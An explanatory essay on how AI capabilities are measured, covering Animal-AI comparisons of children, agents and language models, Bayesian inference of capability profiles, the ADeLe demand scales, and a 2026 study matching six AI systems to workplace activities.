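Beyret and colleagues had written that human performance on the tests was close to 100%. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* by turning 40 of the tasks, four from each of ten levels, into an online game for children aged six to ten. After excluding those that did badly on the simplest level, they analysed the results of 52 of the 59 children who finished the game and 30 of the 61 competition agents.

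On average, the children got 60.5% of the available points and the agents 34.1%. The two groups did about equally well at reaching food and choosing between rewards in plain view, but the children did significantly better on the other eight levels. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks. The researchers found no clear difference between age groups, although the smallest group had only seven children.

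Unlike the agents, the children had practice rounds and a chance to improve from one task to the next, and they had twice as much time. But the agents received exact information about their own speed, which the children had to read from the screen. This may be why the two best agents beat the average child on several of the tasks in which the lights went out.

The children also had difficulties that probably had little to do with understanding objects. The average child failed two tasks that involved hooking a reward out of a forbidden area, although babies can solve a physical version with a string at about 42 weeks. Players cannot pull in the game, so they have to push the handle while facing away from the food, or reverse into it, and they cannot see the whole scene at once. Children who often played joystick games also tended to have a different pattern of scores from those who did not.

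The agents' mistakes were more informative than their average scores. The competition winner, Trrrrr, reached food inside a Y-shaped fence but failed when the food and the agent swapped places. Both top agents kept driving into a transparent block with food behind it. Voudouris and colleagues suggested that the agents were responding to patterns of pixels rather than to objects.

The results on object permanence were less clear. In one task, the reward rolled behind a screen, and Ironbar passed where the average child failed. But on the object permanence level overall, it did only as well as a child in the bottom quarter. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent has the ability. Cheke and colleagues also approached this problem with Bayesian analysis of Animal-AI results.

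### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cheke was one of the two senior authors. Each model received a picture from the agent's position and replied with a command to move a certain distance or turn by a certain angle. It could also write down its reasoning. After each command it received a new picture, with a limit of 30 commands per attempt. Each model tried every task three times, so it had 12 attempts at each level.

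The models managed some of the tasks in the first two levels, which involve reaching food and choosing between rewards, but only occasional ones after that. They never did better than the ten best competition entries. They did about as well on four levels, but scores there were so low that any difference would have been hard to detect. The children did better than the models at every level, though the gap was less clear on the four where their ranges of scores overlapped. In a second experiment, the researchers showed the models a worked example with pictures in place of the children's introductory video, but this made no notable difference on the three easiest levels.

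Mecattaf and colleagues concluded that the models "may" lack some of the physical common sense that children have. They were right to be cautious, because steering was much harder for the models, and a model that missed food in plain view would probably miss hidden food too, even if it had the common sense being tested. Children could correct their course continuously, but a model that turned right round saw nothing during the turn and could miss food at its side. The models often lined up almost correctly and just missed the food. Small corrections were awkward because the models had instructions not to turn by less than 25 degrees.

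All three models date from mid-2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Later results on visual puzzles also depended heavily on format. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% when it received the grids as numbers. After the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, however, Mitchell wrote that no current model had done well on ARC when given the grids as images. These puzzles test spatial reasoning but involve no movement, so they cannot show whether models have become better at acting in a physical setting.

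### Do the tasks measure the same thing?

A hungry jay and a trained network start a test with very different histories. The jay wants food, has lived among solid objects and belongs to a species that hides food. The network has learned to link certain colours with points, under conditions its developers chose. In an object-permanence test, the jay may have the most trouble remembering where the food went, while the network may have the most trouble recognising food in mid-air.

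Beyret and colleagues accept that conclusions about AI need even more caution than conclusions about animals. They recommend many varied tests of each skill, because a lucky strategy is unlikely to work on all of them. They also want researchers to disclose how they trained an agent, especially now that the 900 tests are public and developers can train on them. The 2022 comparison lacked this information because entrants kept their methods private. Voudouris and colleagues therefore warned against treating the agents' poor results as evidence of a limit of reinforcement learning in general.

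It is also uncertain how well behaviour in the arena predicts behaviour elsewhere. Mecattaf and colleagues argue that their tests have construct validity because the tasks come from experiments that psychologists have validated with people and animals. But a physical task may lose some of that validity when it becomes a computer game, as the children's trouble with the hooks suggests. A direct check would compare a system's results in the arena with its results in another setting, such as controlling a robot in a real room. Neither the competition nor the two later comparisons included such a check.

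A related objection is that a simulation can leave out whatever made a task interesting. For example, one team modelled how cockatoos open a puzzle box by removing a metal disc and then a bar. The real bird had to work the disc free with its beak and claws, but in the model this was a single yes-or-no step. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina respond to this objection in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* (2024), where they argue that animal researchers should make more use of computer models. In a survey they cite, only 75 of 319 researchers used them.

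They reply that all scientific models simplify but can still be useful alongside experiments and observation. They say researchers should state what each model leaves out and consider what they gain or lose by leaving it out. They also describe two models of food-hiding birds by Brea, Clayton and Gerstner. One model replays past experiences, while the other only links what, where and when with states such as hunger. Both matched the behaviour of real birds, which supports the view that a bird could pass a What-Where-When test without reliving the past.

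This is a good defence of using simulations to develop explanations of animal behaviour, since researchers can then test those explanations on animals. It is a weaker reason to trust a simulation's predictions about how an AI system will behave in the real world, where details the simulation left out may cause the system to fail.

### Mitchell's case for similar methods

Mitchell reached similar conclusions through her own research on language models. In her NeurIPS keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, she recommended that AI researchers adopt methods from the study of babies and animals. The written version of the talk lists the comment by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz among related papers.

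Mitchell considers control experiments perhaps the most important of these methods, and illustrates them with a long dispute over a study of babies. In the 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. In 2012 a second team pointed out that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scene with the helper. When the team made it bounce in both scenes, the babies chose each puppet about equally often. The first study's lead researcher disputed this in 2015 with new experiments, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks AI research has too few exchanges of this kind.

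Her group also looked at how models reach correct answers. They gave o3 and two other models a simpler set of grid puzzles, each based on one concept such as "inside" and "outside", and asked for the rule as well as the solution. When the models solved a puzzle correctly, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, the rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference. The stated rules are only indirect evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, because a model may describe one rule and use another.

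## Inferring an AI system's capabilities from its pattern of results

An AI system's score of 85% on a test doesn't show which questions it will get wrong next. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare the score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of their attempts, which is of little use without the heights of the bar. But someone who knows that the athlete can clear two metres can predict that they will fail at three.

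Cheke and her collaborators have tried to measure AI systems in a similar way. The height of the bar corresponds to task demand, or how much of an ability a task requires. The athlete's two metres correspond to a capability, an underlying ability that researchers infer from results on many tasks. A capability profile is a set of estimates, one for each capability.

Inferring an AI system's capabilities from its pattern of results requires more detailed results than AI developers usually publish. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023), Cheke and 15 co-authors recommended that researchers break results down by the features of the problems and release the result for every question. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell said that a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers was not enough to decide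 whether to trust ChatGPT with legal work, because ChatGPT might fail at tasks that are important or common. In the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, his co-author Anthony Cohn similarly said that a system that judges credit card applications could be very accurate overall and still be biased against a minority of applicants.

In the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research*, Mitchell, another co-author, called the recommendations just a start, because much AI development happens in companies that are not bound by academic publishing rules. Results for every question are also useful only to someone who knows what each question requires.

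### Working backwards from successes and failures

Voudouris gives the example of a self-driving car tested on roads with more or fewer bends, in more or less fog. If it crashes on a winding road in fog, either the bends or the fog could be the cause. Its results on winding roads in clear weather and on straight roads in fog would help to tell the two apart.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method. They label each task with its demands, write down how capabilities and demands should combine to produce success, and then work backwards from the results to the capabilities. For simple food-finding tasks in the Animal-AI Environment, the core of their formula is:

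chance of success = σ(navigation − distance) × σ(vision − smallness)

Navigation and vision are the agent's capabilities, and the distance and smallness of the food are the demands. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when capability equals demand, and more when capability is higher. Burden and colleagues multiply the two probabilities because good navigation is no help to an agent that cannot see the food. The full version also treats food behind the agent as harder to reach, and allows for noise and a preference for turning left or right.

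Suppose there are only two possible explanations of an invented agent's behaviour, and they are equally likely at the start. It may be a poor navigator with good vision (navigation 1, vision 1.9) or a good navigator with poor vision (navigation 5, vision 0). The formula gives these chances of success:

| Food | Poor navigator, good vision | Good navigator, poor vision |
|---|---|---|
| Small (1.9) and distant (4) | 2% | 10% |
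| Large (0) and distant (4) | 4% | 37% |

The agent fails to get the small, distant food. Both explanations predicted this, so they remain almost equally likely (52% to 48%). It then gets the large, distant food, and the probability that it is a good navigator with poor vision rises to 89%. The real method updates probabilities in the same way, but over a continuous range of values for every capability at once.

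The method also needs only one subject, as long as the tasks vary enough. The common factor in Cheke's memory tests, by contrast, came from comparing many children. Burden and colleagues consider this an advantage for AI, because estimates that depend on a comparison group can change whenever new systems are added to it.

They applied the method to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, using 69 of the simpler tasks. Two entrants with similar success rates had very different estimated capabilities. Daydayup passed 52% of the tasks and scored an estimated 3.48 out of 5.3 for navigation and 0.74 out of 1.9 for vision. AirbrainNM passed 54% and scored an estimated 1.50 for navigation and 1.32 for vision. However, daydayup's navigation estimate had a standard deviation of 1.26, so 69 tasks were too few to be confident about the difference.

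Burden and colleagues also held out a fifth of the tasks and used the profiles to predict the results on them. For entrants that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, this worked better than using their average success rate. Entrants at the extremes had less variation in their results to explain, but the formula may also fit them poorly. Ignoring noise, it gives even a perfect agent only an 87% chance of passing the easiest possible task, while the best entrants passed 99% of tasks.

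Nobody knows the true capabilities of those entrants, so the researchers ran a second test with 30 synthetic agents. One team invented the agents and simulated their results on a set of object-permanence tasks. The other team, which had not seen the agents' profiles, described about 75% of the agents correctly from those results. The method was particularly good at identifying agents that had object permanence but failed because of some other weakness.

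The method did not detect the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to where the food was last visible. Another agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The formula had no term for the type of task, so the method rated the agent as lacking object permanence and having trouble with platforms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the object-permanence estimate was 0.13 for the 13 agents built only from features in the formula and 0.28 for all 30 agents.

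Researchers can use the method to compare the explanations they include, but not to find ones they missed. They therefore still need control tasks, and experts who know which shortcuts to expect.

### Rating the demands of existing tests

Having experts analyse every task is expensive. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used a language model to do much of this analysis. Their framework, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, since a system may have memorised a familiar question or may make a mistake in a long one.

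Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels, from 0 to "5 or above", with examples. A story in which someone looks for a marble where they left it, unaware that it has moved, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems.

To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the demand for that ability, and find the demand level at which the system has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added many copies of the hardest questions, the percentage correct would fall below 40%, but the ability estimate would still be 4.3.

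The ratings also help explain why a model can get very different scores on different tests. In the *Nature* version of the research, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a small DeepSeek model that got 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another. Its reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions on the first benchmark required levels of 0 to 2, and those on the second about 4 or 5.

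This accounts for many of the conflicting scores, but it doesn't show whether a model reached its correct answers by the intended reasoning, which was the problem Mitchell's group found with grid puzzles. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) nevertheless presents it as resolving the debate about whether AI can reason.

An obvious objection is that a language model is rating the tests used on language models. Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of five people, who discussed theirs until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as people do, but weaker evidence that the rubrics capture what makes a question hard for an AI system.

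Successful prediction is better evidence of that. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the demand ratings and one AI system's past results, then used it to predict whether that system would succeed on new questions. On familiar kinds of test, the program distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, and its probabilities were more accurate. Its advantage was larger on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe* page, the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

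That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded. If a model gets 80% of questions right, a program that always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. The result is also more direct evidence for the demand ratings than for the ability profiles, because the program learned from the ratings and did not use the 18 ability estimates.

### Profiling six AI systems

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić, Patrick Quinn, Hernández-Orallo and Cheke combined the two methods to assess which AI systems suit which kinds of work. The consultancy Accenture supported the research. The team chose 18 capabilities that most adults share, including planning, causal reasoning, several kinds of memory, and theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and want). An employer can assume that a job applicant has these capabilities, but not that an AI system does.

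GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated how much of each capability 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks require, from 0 (not required) to 5 (a level that few people would reach). Nearly a thousand of the questions came from INTUIT, a 2025 test of intuitive reasoning that Prunty, Cheke and two colleagues designed for both people and language models.

The two models' ratings barely agreed on how much the questions required attention and inhibitory control, or prospective memory (remembering to do what one had planned), so Prunty and colleagues dropped both capabilities. For the other 16, correlations between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Questions that required one capability often required others too, which made the capabilities' effects hard to separate, so the team merged the 16 into eight.

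Prunty and colleagues accept that using language models as raters could be circular. They reply that the raters only apply rubrics written by people, and that other studies have found good agreement between language models and human experts. But they measured agreement only between two language models, which may make the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the six systems tested. Having people rate a sample of the questions would be a stronger check.

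The team then estimated the profiles with a version of Burden and colleagues' method in which the weakest relevant capability counts most. One point in the table equals one demand level.

| Capability | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 2.95 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 2.59 | 4.32 |
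| Language | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 4.93 | 2.22 | 4.07 |
| Information integration and control | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 2.21 | 4.19 | 2.91 |
| Episodic memory | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 2.98 | 4.51 | 3.06 |
| Action planning and simulation | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 2.31 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 2.05 | 1.30 | −0.51 |
| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.34 | 1.58 |
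| Average | 3.70 | 3.38 | 2.88 | 2.79 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
| Questions correct | 73.3% | 68.4% | 61.8% | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.8% |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that all six systems are strongest in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. The two Gemini 3 models stand out mainly for integrating information, and 3.1 Pro also for planning.

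Comparisons between systems are more convincing than comparisons between capabilities. The rubrics define levels separately for each capability, and the team does not assume that level 4 in one is as hard as level 4 in another. A system that scores higher for semantic memory than for planning is therefore not clearly better at semantic memory. On average, the systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions involving semantic memory and 57.3% of those involving planning, yet their average scores were 5.59 for semantic memory and 1.99 for planning.

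Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the fewest questions correctly but has by far the highest score for object permanence. Most of the benchmarks are text-based, so this score reflects the ability to understand text about hidden objects more than the ability to keep track of them, which agents need in the Animal-AI Environment. Object permanence was also the hardest capability to separate statistically from the others.

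To test the method, the team simulated 20 agents with known profiles and tried to recover those profiles. The correlation between true and estimated scores was between 0.76 and 0.92 for every capability. For an agent's overall level, the correlation was only 0.12 when the team analysed each agent separately, but it rose to 0.98 when they fitted all the agents together with a common reference point.

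The fix makes overall levels depend on which other systems are in the analysis, a kind of dependence Burden and colleagues had wanted to avoid. The simulation used the same assumptions to create the results as to interpret them, so it shows that the method works if those assumptions are right. Burden and colleagues' blind test was tougher and exposed mistakes that the simulation could not. Prunty and colleagues leave it to future research to check whether performance on real tasks fits their assumptions.

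### Matching systems to jobs

To find out what work requires, the team surveyed employees in six areas: warehouses and logistics; manufacturing and repair; data and programming; administration and planning; customer service, marketing and HR; and hospitality, sales and client care. After quality checks, they kept 410 of 539 responses, 85 from partner companies and 325 from people recruited online.

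Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they then chose five capabilities for an imaginary "robot helper" and divided 100 points among them. Problem solving and decision making were at or near the top in every area. Planning, language, and factual, working and procedural memory received the most points for almost every activity. The company and online samples gave similar answers for most activities, but not for coding, which only about 20 people rated.

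A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability scores, weighted by these points. Suppose, with invented weights, that dealing with clients is 50% social cognition, 30% language and 20% action planning:

- GPT-4o-mini: 0.5 × 4.18 + 0.3 × 4.93 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 3.58
- o4-mini: 0.5 × 4.42 + 0.3 × 2.90 + 0.2 × 1.63 = 3.41

GPT-4o-mini ranks higher, although o4-mini answered many more of the benchmark questions correctly. If planning counted for 50% and social cognition for 20%, o4-mini would rank higher, with 2.57 to GPT-4o-mini's 2.33.

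The example also shows the main weakness of the calculation. GPT-4o-mini scores well despite having almost no measured ability to plan, because its language ability compensates. The model may fail if the job requires even modest planning. The employees rated how important each capability was, but not how much of it the job required. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and describe suitability as a way to compare systems, not as a probability of success. The calculation can be made stricter by giving weak capabilities more weight, but setting a real threshold would require rating the work on the 0 to 5 scale.

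With the actual weights, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. An employer who looked only at the percentage of correct answers would also have chosen Gemini 3.1 Pro. The profiles were more useful for comparing activities. Averaged over the six systems, suitability was highest for administration (3.47) and research (3.31), and lowest for using physical tools (2.43) and long-term planning (2.50). In a map the team produced for one company from 35 employees' answers, communicating and researching were the clearest opportunities for using AI.

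These scores could mislead an employer in several ways. When people describe their work, they may overlook capabilities they use automatically, such as object permanence. An AI system may do a job differently from a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of coding, where people rely heavily on planning but AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. Companies also increasingly give AI systems external memory and other tools, which can make up for weaknesses in the underlying model.

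The team therefore recommends using the scores to decide what to try first, much as an employer might use an aptitude test to shortlist candidates for a probationary period. They did not compare the scores with the six systems' performance in any actual workplace, so even the shortlisting is untested. A pilot that included some low-scoring activities would show whether the method rejects the right ones.

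### The case for predictable failure

Prunty and colleagues argue that predictability matters more than reliability. If a company knows which tasks a system will fail at, it can give those tasks to people and let the system do the rest. If failures are unpredictable, someone has to check everything, which takes up much of the time the system saved. They therefore consider a weaker system with systematic failures "substantially more deployable" than one that scores higher but fails unpredictably. They cite *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), which Cheke also co-wrote, in support.

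Cheke and her co-authors have made this case, which concerns whether a particular system is fit for a particular use. Burden and colleagues, for example, write that comparing a system's profile with a task's demands can help determine whether deploying the system is "safe and worthwhile".

*Reverse Turing tests for human-machine task suitability assessments should be profile-driven* is another paper by Prunty, Cheke and others, from May 2026. The workplace study cites it to support profiling people and AI systems on the same scales, so that an employer could decide which work to give to each. This would require a much shorter test, because people can answer only a small fraction of the 19,535 questions.

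The argument for predictability is sound when failures do little harm or are easy to intercept, but it depends on how accurate the predictions are. Even at the 88% accuracy that Microsoft reports for ADeLe, a company with 1,000 tasks would get wrong predictions for about 120. Some of those would be tasks that the company gave to people but could have automated. The rest would be unexpected failures, which the company would still need a way to catch.
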